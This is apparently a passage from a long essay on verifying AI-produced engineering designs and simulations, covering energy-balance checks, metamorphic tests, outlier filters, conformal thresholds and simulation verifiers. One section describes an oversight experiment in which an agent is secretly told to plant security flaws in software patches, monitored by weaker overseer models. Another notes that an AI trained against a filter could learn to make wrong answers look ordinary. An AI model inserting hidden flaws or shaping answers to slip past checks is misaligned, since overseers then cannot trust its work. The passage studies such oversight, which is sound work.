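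The failed condition therefore reveals two of the reviewer's assumptions, that the exchanger has tubes and that a handbook range is a limit. A handbook range only summarises what people have built, so a design outside it may still work, whereas one that violates an energy balance cannot work as described. Rejecting an answer merely for being unusual is a separate policy with its own drawbacks. The sensible next step is to ask the AI for the plate type, the water speed in the channels and the pressure needed to drive it. If the design is a clean plate exchanger with powerful pumps, 1.5 m² is credible, though with little margin.

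### What the exchanger could still get wrong

Even if the reply is satisfactory, the exchanger can fail in ways that none of these conditions touches.

- Fouling. A tenth of a millimetre of limescale, with a conductivity of 2 W/m K, would cut the coefficient from 4.8 to 3.9. The hot water would then leave at nearly 54 °C instead of 50. Energy still balances perfectly in a fouled exchanger.
- Leaks. A pinhole in a plate lets one stream into the other while barely changing any temperature. If one side carries drinking water and the other a corrosion inhibitor, the pinhole matters more than the heat.
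- Fatigue. Pressure pulses and repeated starts can crack a plate after some years. The heat calculation contains no stress and no history of use.
- A wrong requirement. Perhaps the process downstream needs water at 45 °C.

A reviewer can write further conditions for some of these failures, such as a maximum stress range for the plates, but only if someone has thought of the failure first.

### Changing the input in a known way

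Often a reviewer doesn't know what a program should output for any particular input, but does know how the output should change when the input changes. Software testers call such a rule a *metamorphic relation*. T. Y. Chen and colleagues introduced the idea in 1998, and it suits the programs that Weyuker had called non-testable, because it compares a program's outputs with each other. In the notation of *Automated identification of metamorphic test scenarios for an ocean-modeling application* (2020), the relation is

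f(g(X)) = h(f(X))

where f is the program, X the input, g the change to the input and h the matching change in the output.

A reviewer can run two tests on a program that predicts heat exchanger performance without knowing any correct outlet temperature. Putting two identical exchangers in parallel and doubling both flows should double the heat transferred and leave the outlet temperatures unchanged. If water's properties stay constant, raising both inlet temperatures by 5 degrees should raise both outlet temperatures by 5 degrees.

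The relation must be true, however, and one that seems obvious may be false. For example, more cooling water can require a larger heat exchanger. Haslego and Polley describe an engineer who specified a generous flow of cooling water because that suits a shell-and-tube design. A plate exchanger built to the same specification needed an area of about 60 m², because the pressure available to drive so much water limited the design. Cutting the flow by almost two-thirds, and letting the water return warmer, reduced the area to about 17 m². A reviewer who tested a plate-sizing program on the assumption that more water never requires a larger exchanger would have rejected correct answers.

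Metamorphic relations can also test a diagnosis while the machine keeps running. Suppose an AI attributes a 108 Hz vibration to a cracked outer ring in a bearing. If the bearing has nine balls, each with a diameter one fifth that of the circle their centres travel, a ball passes any given point on the outer ring 3.6 times per turn of the shaft. At 30 turns a second, a crack in that ring would therefore cause vibration at 108 Hz. If the operator raises the speed by 10 per cent, the vibration should move to about 119 Hz. A vibration that stays at 108 Hz has some other cause, such as a resonance in the frame. A shift to 119 Hz supports the diagnosis but doesn't confirm a crack, because a dent in the same ring would produce the same shift.

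*Bug or not Bug?* (2023) notes that in software, too, a violated relation makes a fault very likely, but a pass doesn't rule one out. *Testing Scientific Software* (2018), a review of the field, adds that testers have to find the relations by hand from their knowledge of the program, and can miss important ones.

Experiments on learned engineering models show that the method can find faults that ordinary accuracy measures miss. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates*, tested a neural network that predicts flow past a cylinder in a channel. Its median error over one time step was about 2 per cent. The team then reflected the channel from side to side, which should have reflected the predicted flow as well. It didn't, but they couldn't attribute this to the network, because the cylinder sat 7.2 millimetres off centre and the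 mesh had no exact mirror image. So they built a perfectly symmetrical channel with no cylinder. There, two predictions that should have been identical differed by about as much as the size of the predictions. All six trained versions of the network failed on all three inputs. An empty channel is unlike the training data, so this test doesn't measure the error in ordinary use, but it shows that the network hadn't learned the symmetry. *Metamorphic Testing of Learned Spatial Surrogates for Transit Accessibility* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models that were accurate by conventional measures still responded wrongly to controlled changes.

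Li and colleagues were strict about when a relation applies. They did not judge absolute conservation of mass, because their measurement method showed an imbalance even in the reference simulation. For fast air flow over a wing section, they did not apply the usual rule for incompressible flow, because density varied by a factor of more than two. A less careful tester could have reported the mass imbalance and the violation of the incompressible-flow rule as defects in the network.

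The team also planted ten faults in the software around the network, and its relations caught five. No relation caught the faults that multiplied the whole output by a constant from 1.1 to 4, because a prediction and its mirror image still match when both are scaled equally. The relations caught a fault that set the crosswise velocity to zero at 99 per cent of the mesh points, but missed the version that set it to zero everywhere, because a flow with no crosswise motion is symmetrical. A solved case with known velocities could catch the larger of these errors, since it tests the size of the answer as well as its pattern.

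### An AI agent that tries to falsify simulations

Some AI systems now check their own work against plausibility conditions. *AutoMOOSE* (Manna, Chan and Sankaranarayanan, March 2026) describes a system in which six language-model agents set up, run and analyse materials simulations from a single plain-English request. The last agent, the Skeptic, tries to falsify each finished simulation and labels it credible only if it passes every test.

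The main example is hot copper. Metals consist of small crystals called grains, and in hot metal the larger grains grow while the smaller ones vanish. The Skeptic uses five tests:

- The number of grains, N, never rises.
- The simulation starts with the number of grains the user requested.
- 1/N rises in a straight line over time, as theory predicts, with a goodness of fit (R²) of at least 0.90, where 1 is perfect.
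- When several runs differ only in temperature, the growth rates increase with temperature and follow the standard law for heat-driven processes.
- The run reaches its planned end time.

The Skeptic accepted 15 of the 25 test tasks. Four runs behaved normally but fell short of the 0.90 fit. The other six failed to finish, and the team traced these failures to two faults in how the system wrote its input files. In four of these six runs, it had used placeholder constants instead of copper's, which made the boundaries between grains orders of magnitude too mobile. In the two three-dimensional runs, the time steps were too large. The team corrected both faults.

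Three of the four runs with placeholder constants passed the straight-line test, with a fit of 0.92, and failed only because they didn't finish. If they had finished, they would probably have counted as credible. These results weaken Manna and colleagues' claim that the Skeptic caught simulations that look right but are physically wrong. Many materials coarsen along a straight line, so the test can't distinguish copper from something else. A condition on the growth *rate*, compared with other copper runs at similar temperatures, would have had a better chance of catching these runs.

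The published prompts ask for as many as 200 grains, but no run in the table of results starts with more than 30. Either the team ran different prompts from the published ones, or the Skeptic's test compared the starting number with something other than the number requested.

The Skeptic accepted exactly the 15 runs that met the benchmark's own criteria: a valid input file, a completed run, a falling number of grains, a fit of at least 0.90 and a positive growth rate. Most of these criteria repeat the Skeptic's tests, so the results were almost certain to match, yet the paper treats the match as corroboration.

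The 0.90 threshold probably rejects sound simulations as well. Hand-written reference runs with 15 grains scored only 0.75 at 450 K and 0.80 at 600 K. The theory describes large populations, and a count that drops from 15 to 13 fits a straight line poorly even when the simulation is good. In a later set of 1,000 runs, the team applied the same threshold along with others. At the two lowest temperatures, none of the 80 runs that began with 20 grains qualified, while all 80 that began with 200 did.

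A straight line can also have the wrong slope. In the four-temperature demonstration, the rates fitted the expected temperature law with an R² of 0.994, but the slope implied an energy barrier of 0.296 electronvolts when the user had entered 0.230. Larger simulations gave 0.228, so the gap came from using too few grains. Comparing the recovered barrier with the entered one is a much stricter test than checking whether the points lie on a line. It still can't show that 0.230 is right for real copper, because the simulation only returns what the user put in.

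The Skeptic's checks are more reliable in the team's second example, an iron–chromium alloy that separates into iron-rich and chromium-rich regions. The total amount of chromium must stay constant, and it drifted by 6 parts per million, within the limit of 10. The total energy fell, and the two regions ended close to their known equilibrium compositions. Constant chromium and falling energy are exact laws of the model and hold however small the sample. A simulation with the wrong mobility would also satisfy both laws and reach the same end state, but at the wrong speed.

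### What a pass is worth

The value of a pass depends on how often wrong answers also pass. In odds form, Bayes' rule is

odds after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of right answers / pass rate of wrong answers)

Suppose right answers pass a condition 98 per cent of the time, wrong answers pass it 50 per cent of the time, and the reviewer starts at even odds. One pass multiplies the odds by 0.98/0.50 = 1.96, which raises the probability that the answer is right from 50 to 66 per cent. Three independent passes multiply the odds by 1.96³, or about 7.5, which raises the probability to 88 per cent. If the three conditions all test the same thing, as the two conductance calculations for the heat exchanger do, the probability stays at 66 per cent after all three passes.

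A failure is far more informative than a pass. It multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by 0.02/0.50, lowering a probability of 50 per cent to about 4 per cent. A reviewer who began 90 per cent confident would still be about 26 per cent confident, which is high enough to justify looking for a mistake in the condition before discarding the answer.

More conditions also mean more false rejections. If ten independent conditions each reject 2 per cent of correct answers, about 18 per cent of correct answers fail at least one. It's better to have a few conditions that detect different faults. *Metamorphic Relation Prioritization for Effective Regression Testing* (2021) notes that some relations tend to detect the same type of fault and that a diverse set finds more faults. AI systems don't reliably choose a diverse set. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) lists "generic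 consistency checks" among the reasons agents' own tests passed wrong code.

The share of wrong answers that pass, assumed here to be 50 per cent, is hard to know. That guess isn't especially pessimistic, since half of the faults Li and colleagues planted went undetected, though planted faults may not resemble natural ones. The share can be much higher if an AI has been trained with the condition as a reward. In that case 95 per cent of its wrong answers might pass, and a pass would raise the probability that an answer is correct only from 50 to 51 per cent.

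A reviewer can roughly gauge which errors the conditions catch by introducing errors into an answer on purpose, as the DeepMind team did with the Signal code, and seeing which conditions it then fails. For the heat exchanger, changing the cold outlet to 45 °C violates the energy balance. An answer with the area cut by a tenth, to 1.35 m², still meets every condition. The implied coefficient rises to 5.3 kW/m² K, which is close to Haslego and Polley's example, and the other conditions give the same results as before. If the true coefficient is 4.8 kW/m² K, the smaller exchanger would cool its hot water to about 52 °C instead of 50 °C.

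## Filters that reject outrageous answers

An *outlier filter* is a rule that blocks or sets aside answers too far from what is known or thought possible. A reviewer who rejected the 1.5 m² heat exchanger because its coefficient lay outside a handbook range would be using one. Unlike an energy balance, such a filter rests only on the experience that absurd-looking answers are usually wrong. Filters are still attractive when an AI produces thousands of proposals, because they are quick and nobody has to understand the designs. How much they help depends on how often strange answers are wrong.

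### Measuring how strange an answer is

The simplest filter is a list of hard limits. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, used one in a computer search for new detector designs. These instruments sense tiny distortions of space by bouncing laser light between mirrors. The program could place mirrors up to 4 kilometres apart, give them masses from 10 grams to 200 kilograms, and have them reflect up to 3.5 megawatts of light. The team matched these ranges to those for Voyager, a planned successor to the LIGO detectors in the United States.

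Anyone can read and question such a list, but each limit covers only one quantity, and someone has to choose it well. The team at first allowed mirrors as close as 10 centimetres apart. Some simplified designs stayed within every limit but still had unacceptably high thermal noise, because light between closely spaced mirrors falls on a small spot, where coating vibrations matter more. The team raised the minimum distance to 5 metres and optimised the designs again.

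A filter can also measure how far a proposal lies from the designs on which a surrogate model was trained. It has to consider combinations, since a proposal can be ordinary in every dimension and still be unlike anything in the data. Suppose that in past brackets, thickness and width had a correlation of 0.9, so thick brackets were nearly always wide. The Mahalanobis distance allows for this. If x and y are a new bracket's thickness and width, in standard deviations from the average, and r is the correlation, then

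distance² = (x² − 2rxy + y²) / (1 − r²).

A bracket that is one standard deviation above average in both thickness and width has a distance of about 1.0. If it is one standard deviation above average in thickness but one below in width, the distance is about 4.5, although neither measurement is unusual by itself.

A small distance is weak evidence that a design is good. Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design*, which describes the detector work of Rana Adhikari's research group, notes that some beam splitters in the new designs need a reflectivity accurate to about 0.1 per cent, while others tolerate changes of 10 per cent. Two detectors could therefore be almost identical by a general measure of distance yet perform very differently.

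Engineers can avoid defining distance by training several surrogate models on the same data, each from a different random start, and comparing their predictions. If five models predict that a beam will sag by 4.0, 4.1, 4.1, 4.1 and 4.2 millimetres, the data probably constrain the answer. Predictions of 2.9, 3.1, 4.4, 6.3 and 8.0 millimetres would mean that the data leave the answer uncertain. But models trained on the same data can share a mistake. All six versions of the flow network that Li and colleagues tested failed the same symmetry test, so agreement among networks like these would be poor evidence that any of them was right.

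### Setting the threshold with conformal methods

Each of these measures gives a score, and somebody has to decide what score is too high. Engineers often pick a threshold by eye and then have no idea how many sound designs it will reject. Conformal methods set the threshold from past cases so that this rate has a known limit. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, describe the standard procedure, which for engineering designs would work like this:

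1. Collect designs known to be sound and split them at random into a training set and a calibration set.
2. Use only the training set to build a score that is higher for stranger designs.
3. Score every design in the calibration set.
4. Score the new design and count how many calibration designs score at least as high.
5. Add 1 to that count and divide by the number of calibration designs plus 1. The result is the new design's p-value.
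6. Flag the design if its p-value is at or below a chosen limit, such as 0.05.

If three of 99 calibration designs score at least as high as the new one, the new design's p-value is (3 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.04, and the filter flags it because this is below the 5 per cent limit. A new design of the same kind as the calibration designs is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 5 per cent chance of landing in the top five. The calibration set must be large enough, because with only ten designs the smallest possible p-value is 1/11, or about 0.09, and the filter could never flag anything.

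If the new design and the calibration designs are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information, the method has at most a 5 per cent chance of flagging the new one. This guarantee holds for any score, even one drawn from a random number generator, which would flag 5 per cent of sound designs and 5 per cent of unsound ones. The method therefore limits how often sound designs are rejected, but not how often unsound ones pass.

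The 5 per cent is also an average over all the calibration sets an engineer might have collected. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that a company has only one such set, which may be unrepresentative. If each company calibrated its filter on 99 independently drawn designs, about one company in twenty would get a filter that rejects 9 per cent or more of sound designs. They give a stricter version that keeps this rate at or below 5 per cent for, say, at least 90 per cent of companies, though it sometimes detects fewer outliers.

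The calibration designs are supposed to be sound, but some may have undetected faults. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) examines how such faults affect the p-values. In the example, if five of the 99 designs are defective and have extreme scores, any proposal with a less extreme score gets a p-value of at least 0.06, so the filter never flags it.

The greatest difficulty for AI-generated designs is exchangeability, because the guarantee covers only designs that arise in the same way as the old ones. The filter may reject every example of a sound new kind of design without breaking the guarantee. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) describes how exchangeability fails when a program fits a model to past data and then uses the model to propose something better. The proposals depend on the data, and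 the program is built to propose designs that differ from the average.

A reviewer may care more about the share of accepted designs that are bad. *ACS* (2025) describes conformal selection, a method from Jin and Candès that limits the expected share when choosing from a pool of candidates. The method also assumes exchangeability, which *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes isn't natural in applications such as designing biological sequences, where a program generates the candidates.

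*ConfHit* (Laghuvarapu, Jin and Sun, 2026) aims to correct for the difference between old and generated designs. The method is for drug discovery, where an AI proposes a batch of molecules and a laboratory wants to know whether at least one will work before paying to make them. It compares the batch with past molecules that failed, giving more weight to those that resemble what the AI tends to generate. If the batch scores much better than failures would, the method certifies it. Comparing with failures changes which error the method controls. It keeps the chance of certifying a batch with no working molecule at or below a chosen limit. When the evidence is too weak, the method reports that confidence is too low to certify the batch.

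This guarantee depends on the weights, which Laghuvarapu and colleagues usually have to estimate. It also assumes that structure determines a molecule's properties in the same way for old and new molecules. Weighting can't help with a type of molecule that never appears in the past data. One working molecule in a batch is enough only if the laboratory will test the whole batch, which makes this approach unsuitable for something like a bridge, where a city can't build every candidate design to find one that stands.

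### What a filter does to 1,000 proposals

Suppose an AI produces 1,000 designs, of which 200 are sound. Of the 800 unsound designs, 60 per cent look outrageous and the rest look ordinary. A filter rejects 90 per cent of the outrageous unsound designs. It also rejects 20 per cent of the sound designs, because some of them look odd too.

| | Sound | Unsound and outrageous | Unsound but ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
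| Proposed | 200 | 480 | 320 |
| Rejected | 40 | 432 | 0 |
| Passed | 160 | 48 | 320 |

The filter removes 432 unsound designs and 40 sound ones. It passes 368 unsound designs and 160 sound ones, so the share of sound designs rises only from 20 to 30 per cent.

Improving the filter's judgement of strange designs wouldn't help much. Even a filter that rejected every outrageous unsound design and no sound ones would pass 200 sound designs and 320 unsound ones, so 38 per cent of the designs it passed would be sound. To do better, the reviewer needs a check that can find faults in ordinary-looking designs. The heat exchanger with a tenth of its area missing looked ordinary because all its numbers stayed within familiar ranges. An AI trained against the filter could also learn to make more of its wrong answers look ordinary.

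The 40 sound designs are lost only if the filter blocks what it flags. It could instead send all 472 flagged designs for closer study. About 8.5 per cent of them are sound, so reviewers will reject most, but the sound ones could still be accepted. A pass should only mean that a design goes on to the usual checks, since 70 per cent of the designs that pass are unsound.

Sending designs for closer study takes time and requires a second check that is better than the filter. For gravitational wave detectors, this can be the original simulator. In *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025) trained a surrogate model for the search and verified the resulting designs with the slow physics simulator. A controller that has a tenth of a second to open a valve can't wait for a second check, so the filter has to block the command and take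 a different action.

### Two designs that experts thought were wrong

Experts apply an outlier filter whenever they dismiss a design at a glance. Two cases in Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* show how this can go wrong, even for those who know their subject very well.

Adhikari led the team that optimised the LIGO detectors in the mid-2000s. When he and his colleagues later let a program combine lasers, mirrors and other parts freely, the first results were an incomprehensible mess. The team found ways to simplify them, but one effective design still baffled everyone. Adhikari told Quanta that if a student had proposed it, he would have answered, "No, no, that's ridiculous."

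The design sends light through an extra three-kilometre cavity before it reaches the sensor. After months of analysis, the team concluded that the design probably reduces quantum noise with a method that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment. Adhikari estimates that LIGO would have been 10 to 15 per cent more sensitive from the start if its designers had thought of this.

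The full results appeared in *Physical Review X* in 2025. According to Caltech Experimental Gravity, the program found more than 50 designs that outperform Voyager, even after the team had optimised Voyager's settings for comparison. The best design for studying the aftermath of neutron-star collisions would cover about 50 times the volume of space that Voyager would. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so it could detect the same event about 3.7 times as far away. For black-hole mergers across the whole frequency band, the volume covered would be two to five times as large. The Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light's *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events* adds that many of the program's tricks are still completely alien to the researchers.

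The months of analysis showed that a ridiculous-looking design had a sensible physical explanation, but these detectors exist only in simulation, so no one has measured its performance. Caltech Experimental Gravity lists effects still missing from the program's noise model, including ground vibration, thermal motion in the mirror suspensions and the control of mirror alignment, and says that adding them may change which designs are best. *AI designs 50 gravitational wave detectors that could outperform human-made ones* reports that a few of the designs could become upgrades to existing sites after successful tests. Adhikari's imagined refusal would therefore probably have been a false rejection, but only a working detector can confirm that.

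Some suspicion was also justified. When Krenn and colleagues had the program evaluate sensitivity at fewer than 100 frequencies, it found designs that would have scored well but been poor detectors, because they had very narrow resonances at exactly those frequencies.

The outcome of the other case is more certain. Two particles are *entangled* when measurements on them agree more closely than any ordinary shared cause could explain. In 1993 physicists proposed a way to entangle two photons that had never interacted. They would start with two entangled pairs and jointly measure one photon from each, which would entangle the remaining two. Mario Krenn's student Sören Arlt used a design program called PyTheus to look for the best way to do this, and it produced a layout that looked nothing like the known one. Krenn told Quanta, "I was convinced that it must be wrong."

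The layout uses four sources, each of which sometimes emits a pair of photons, with their paths overlapped. When one photon arrives on each of the four paths, either sources 1 and 2 emitted them or sources 3 and 4 did, and nothing about the photons reveals which. In the first case the two outer photons are both vertically polarised, and in the second both are horizontally polarised. Because the two cases can't be told apart, quantum mechanics combines them into a single entangled state,

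(horizontal, horizontal) + (vertical, vertical).

The design needs no entangled pairs at the start and no joint measurement. Krenn's team confirmed with a separate mathematical analysis that it should work. A group at Nanjing University then built it and reported the results in *Entangling independent particles by path identity* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2024). They ran a standard test in which ordinary shared causes can give a value of at most 2, and measured 2.27, with an uncertainty of 0.08. The state they produced matched the intended one with a fidelity of 0.868, where 1 is perfect. Krenn is one of the paper's authors, so the confirmation wasn't wholly independent of him, but the measurement directly tested the claim he had doubted.

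In *Automated discovery of high-dimensional multipartite entanglement with photons that never interacted*, Arlt, Krenn and Gu (2025) propose larger versions designed with PyTheus, including some that entangle eight photons across separate sites. The 2024 experiment makes the principle credible, but it didn't test whether the larger layouts would work with imperfect equipment.

A reviewer can't estimate from these two stories how often experts are wrong about designs that seem absurd. Quanta wrote about them because the designs turned out well, and absurd proposals that fail rarely get articles. The stories do show that knowing a field deeply doesn't prevent false rejections. In both cases the design got a fair hearing because its doubters were curious enough to analyse it and had simulations or mathematics that could show whether it worked.

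### Switching to a trusted controller

Filters can also act while a machine is running. A monitor watches the machine as an AI controller operates it, and if something goes out of bounds, the monitor hands control to a simpler controller that engineers have already verified by proof or testing. The monitor has to switch while the simpler controller can still recover, but it doesn't have to judge the quality of the AI's latest command.

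Suppose an AI controls the inflow to a tank that overflows at 200 centimetres. At worst, the water rises 1 centimetre a second. The fallback controller closes the inlet valve, which takes 10 seconds, so the water could rise another 10 centimetres before the flow stops. The monitor checks the level once a second, which may cost 1 centimetre more, and its sensor can read up to 2 centimetres low. It must therefore switch at a reading of

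200 − 10 − 1 − 2 = 187 centimetres.

A monitor that switched to the fallback only at an outrageous reading such as 199 would act too late, while one that switched at 150 would be safe but would repeatedly interrupt the AI when it was doing nothing wrong. The calculation also assumes that the valve works and that the fallback can take over safely from whatever state the AI has left the machine in. A pump can usually just stop, but an aircraft in flight needs a fallback that can keep it flying.

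It is harder to set the threshold when nobody can calculate what counts as dangerous. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose adjusting it from experience. Scalable oversight means methods by which people, often with AI help, supervise AI on tasks they can't judge unaided. In their method, an AI agent suggests several actions and rates how useful each would be. One option is always a cautious baseline, such as doing nothing. Several weaker AI models, the overseers, also score every action. An action's penalty is the sum of the differences between the overseers' scores for it and their scores for the baseline. The system then chooses the action with the highest value of

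usefulness − λ × penalty,

where λ sets how conservative it is. After each action the system learns whether harm resulted and updates λ:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α).

Here the loss is 1 for a harmful action and 0 for a harmless one, α is the harm rate the user will tolerate, and η is the step size. With α at 0.05 and η at 0.3, one harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions therefore cancel one harmful action, so the system settles at no more than one harmful action in 20.

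Overman and Bayati prove that after T actions, the average loss is at most

α + [(λ\* − λ₀)/η + 1] / T,

where λ₀ is the starting value and λ\* is a value high enough that the system always chooses the baseline. The bound holds for any sequence of situations, even one an adversary has picked, but early on it is loose. If λ\* were 0.8, λ₀ were 0 and η were 0.1, the bound would exceed the target by 9 percentage points after 100 actions and by 0.9 points after 1,000.

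The proof assumes that the baseline is always available and harmless. It also assumes that at least one overseer scores each alternative differently from the baseline, since no λ can hold back an action with no penalty. Finally, it assumes that the system finds out afterwards whether an action did harm. Overman and Bayati show that some delay or random error in this feedback weakens the bound only moderately, but an engineer who never learns whether a diagnosis was right can't provide that feedback.

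In the main experiment, an agent wrote three patches for each of 300 real software problems. Half the time, the agent was secretly told to insert a security flaw in the most thorough patch. Ten overseers running a weaker model scored the patches. Each saw only the patch and four randomly chosen files. The minimal patch, which never contained a planted flaw, was the baseline.

| Policy | Flawed patches chosen | Problems solved |
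|---|---|---|
| Always the minimal patch | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The harm rates stayed close to or below their targets, as the theory predicts. The benefit from the overseers is less clear. Choosing the thorough patch at random 9 per cent of the time, and the minimal one otherwise, would also give about 5 per cent flawed patches and would solve about 13.5 per cent of the problems. On 300 problems, that is two or three fewer than the system solved. At every target, the solve rates of the system and a comparable random choice differ by less than 1.5 percentage points. The guarantee holds even if the overseers are poor at spotting flaws, because the system can always fall back on the baseline.

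A second test used text-based adventure games in which players can lie, steal or do harm. In one game, the unrestricted agent's rate of avoidable violations was 21.5 per cent, and a 10 per cent target cut this to 10.9 per cent. The agent's reward fell only from 54 to 49, and with a 15 per cent target it didn't fall at all. Limiting violations reduces reward little when the harmless action is often a good move anyway.

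The penalty also applies in both directions, so a patch that all ten overseers considered better than the baseline gets the same penalty as one they considered worse by the same amount. This makes the method hard to fool with impressive-looking work, but it also holds back improvements, which are the reason for using a stronger AI.

### When to filter strictly

How strict a filter should be depends on what each mistake costs. If nobody can test a design before using it, the expected gain from accepting it is positive only when

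probability that it is sound > loss from a failure / (loss from a failure + gain from a success).

If a failure loses 999 times as much as a success gains, a design must be at least 99.9 per cent likely to be sound to be worth building. The designs that passed the filter in the example are only 30 per cent likely to be sound, so no sensible owner would build one on that evidence.

Strict filters still make sense for dams, reactors and pressure vessels. A proven design usually exists already, so if a filter rejects a sound new one, engineers lose only the improvement it would have brought. Engineers have also compared their simulators with real measurements within the range of familiar designs, so the remaining checks are more reliable there.

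Tightening a filter can make its results look worse, though. Suppose a stricter version rejects all 480 outrageous unsound designs, but also half of the sound ones. It passes 100 sound designs and 320 unsound ones, so the sound share falls from 30 to 24 per cent. But it also passes 48 fewer unsound designs than before, which may justify losing another 60 sound ones if one accident could kill hundreds of people. However strictly the filter rejects strangeness, it will still pass the 320 unsound designs that look ordinary. A long-run guarantee like Overman and Bayati's doesn't help much here either. They write that their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes, and a 5 per cent long-run failure rate doesn't reassure someone who will approve only three dams in a career.

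Where testing is cheap, a loose filter is better. In the example, the filter saves 472 tests but loses 40 sound designs, or about 12 tests for each sound design lost. If a sound design is worth more than 12 tests, the engineer should test everything. This is often true for a tabletop optics experiment or a small component, where a failed test does no harm beyond its cost.

A gravitational-wave detector falls between these cases. Building one to see whether it works would take years and an enormous budget, but a few months of a physicist's time would cost very little by comparison. Even if only one strange design in twelve were sound, as was true of those the example filter rejected, the most promising ones would be worth that time.

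## Checking the AI's simulations and getting an independent second result

Engineers usually look for faults in ordinary-looking designs by simulating them, and an AI that proposes a design can often supply the simulation too. Such a simulation is weak evidence, because a misunderstanding that spoiled the design will probably be in the simulation as well. For example, an AI designs a steel beam with a span L of 6 metres, a load w of 10 kilonewtons per metre and a bending stiffness EI of 16.8 million N m². The beam will sit on brackets that let its ends tilt, and the glass below it cracks if the middle sags by more than 6 millimetres. The AI wrongly assumes that the walls hold the ends rigid. The standard formulas for the sag are

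rigid ends: wL⁴ / 384EI = 2.0 mm

ends free to tilt: 5wL⁴ / 384EI = 10.0 mm

The simulation predicts 2.0 millimetres, so the design appears safe, but the real beam will break the glass. The program runs without a warning and solves its equations correctly. The forces balance too, since each support carries 30 kilonewtons in either case.

### Loud and silent errors

Park, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations*, sort AI agents' mistakes by how easily someone would notice them. If a user asks for a time step of 2 femtoseconds and the agent sets 1, the simulation takes longer but the result is sound. If the agent sets 10, the simulation crashes, which is a *loud error*. If it sets 3, it makes a *silent error*, in which the simulation finishes normally and the output looks reasonable but the physics is wrong.

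The team had AI systems calculate how fast lithium ions move through a battery electrolyte. In 30 runs, a group of agents that included AI reviewers made four silent errors and no loud ones. A single agent with the same tools and instructions made 12 silent errors and one loud one in 30 runs. The team hadn't tuned the single agent for its best performance, so the comparison may overstate the group's advantage. Across both setups, 16 of the 17 serious errors were silent.

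*Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira, 2026) reports that an agent built valid factory models in 93 of 108 attempts. The other 15 models ran but gave wrong answers, and only comparison with reference models revealed all of them.

Plausibility conditions don't reliably catch silent errors either. *Reliability by Architecture* (Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi, 2026) describes a request to simulate injecting carbon dioxide underground at 2 kilograms a second for 1,460 days, followed by monitoring until day 3,650. The AI-written inputs set the rate to 5 or 10 kilograms a second and didn't stop the injection on time. Injecting 10 kilograms a second until day 3,650 would put 12.5 times the requested amount into the rock. The mass balance check still passed because the amount of gas stored matched the amount injected.

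A reviewer has to inspect the simulation as well as its output. It makes sense to check the equations first, then the mesh and time step, and then a case with a known solution, before having another team produce a second result with a different method and different code. Refining the mesh first would waste effort if the equations describe the wrong beam.

### Checking which equations the simulation solves

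MOOSE, the simulation platform behind AutoMOOSE, makes the equations fairly easy to check because its input file lists each term as a separate object, along with the materials, starting values and boundary conditions. But an omission can change the simulation without producing an error message. In a simulation of water flowing through rock, for example, MOOSE treats any boundary without a listed condition as sealed, so if the AI forgets to specify an outlet, the simulation has a wall there instead.

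Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, wrote a verifier that looks up the mathematical term for each object in the file and assembles the equations the simulation would solve. It then compares these with the intended equations item by item, marking each satisfied, violated or unresolved. It doesn't run the simulation or rely on a language model's judgement.

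The team tested the verifier by altering 220 files written by experts. The verifier accepted all 962 changes that left the physics the same, such as renaming a variable or splitting one term into two. A plain comparison of objects and values would have flagged 742 of them. The verifier accepted none of the 1,313 changes that altered the physics, such as deleting a term or reversing the sign of a reaction. It flagged 1,286, left nine unresolved, and couldn't reconstruct any equations for the other 18.

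The 220 files are the reference answers for MooseBench, a set of requests written in ordinary engineering language. The first three models in the table wrote a file directly from each request. The two newer models also wrote the specification each file was meant to follow. The last two columns leave out files that had unresolved items but no violations.

| Model | Share of the 220 files that ran | Of these, violated the reference | Of these, met every check |
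|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66% | 41% | 41% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51% | 59% | 29% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 41% | 60% | 33% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 65% | 68% | 26% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 60% | 30% | 56% |

For the first three models, 41 to 60 per cent of the files that ran described a different problem from the one requested. Wrong coefficients were the most common error, followed by wrong boundary conditions, the kind of mistake the AI made with the beam.

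Most of these violations affected the results. The team ran the three models' files for 98 of the requests and compared the results with the reference solutions. Of 63 comparable files with a violation, 56 gave results more than 1 per cent off, and the median error was nearly twice the size of the reference solution. Of 48 files that met every check, six gave results more than 1 per cent off.

The OpenAI models ran with reasoning switched off and had one attempt, so an agent that can reason, run its file and revise it would probably do better. The references aren't perfect either, since the team had to correct 38 reaction terms in 34 of them. The verifier also can't determine whether the mesh is fine enough or the solver has converged.

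The same approach should work for other software in which users write out the equations term by term, such as FEniCS and FreeFEM. If the software hides the equations, a reviewer can still write down the intended equations, supports, loads and material values before opening the AI's model, and then look for each one in the model's settings.

### Repairing a simulation against a wrong specification

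In MooseBench an expert supplies the intended equations. In practice the AI may have only a request, which it has to turn into a specification. Song and colleagues tested what happens when the AI gets this wrong. Each model extracted a specification from the request, wrote a file and had one chance to repair it. In one condition the model itself compared the file with the specification, and in another it received the verifier's report of the same comparison.

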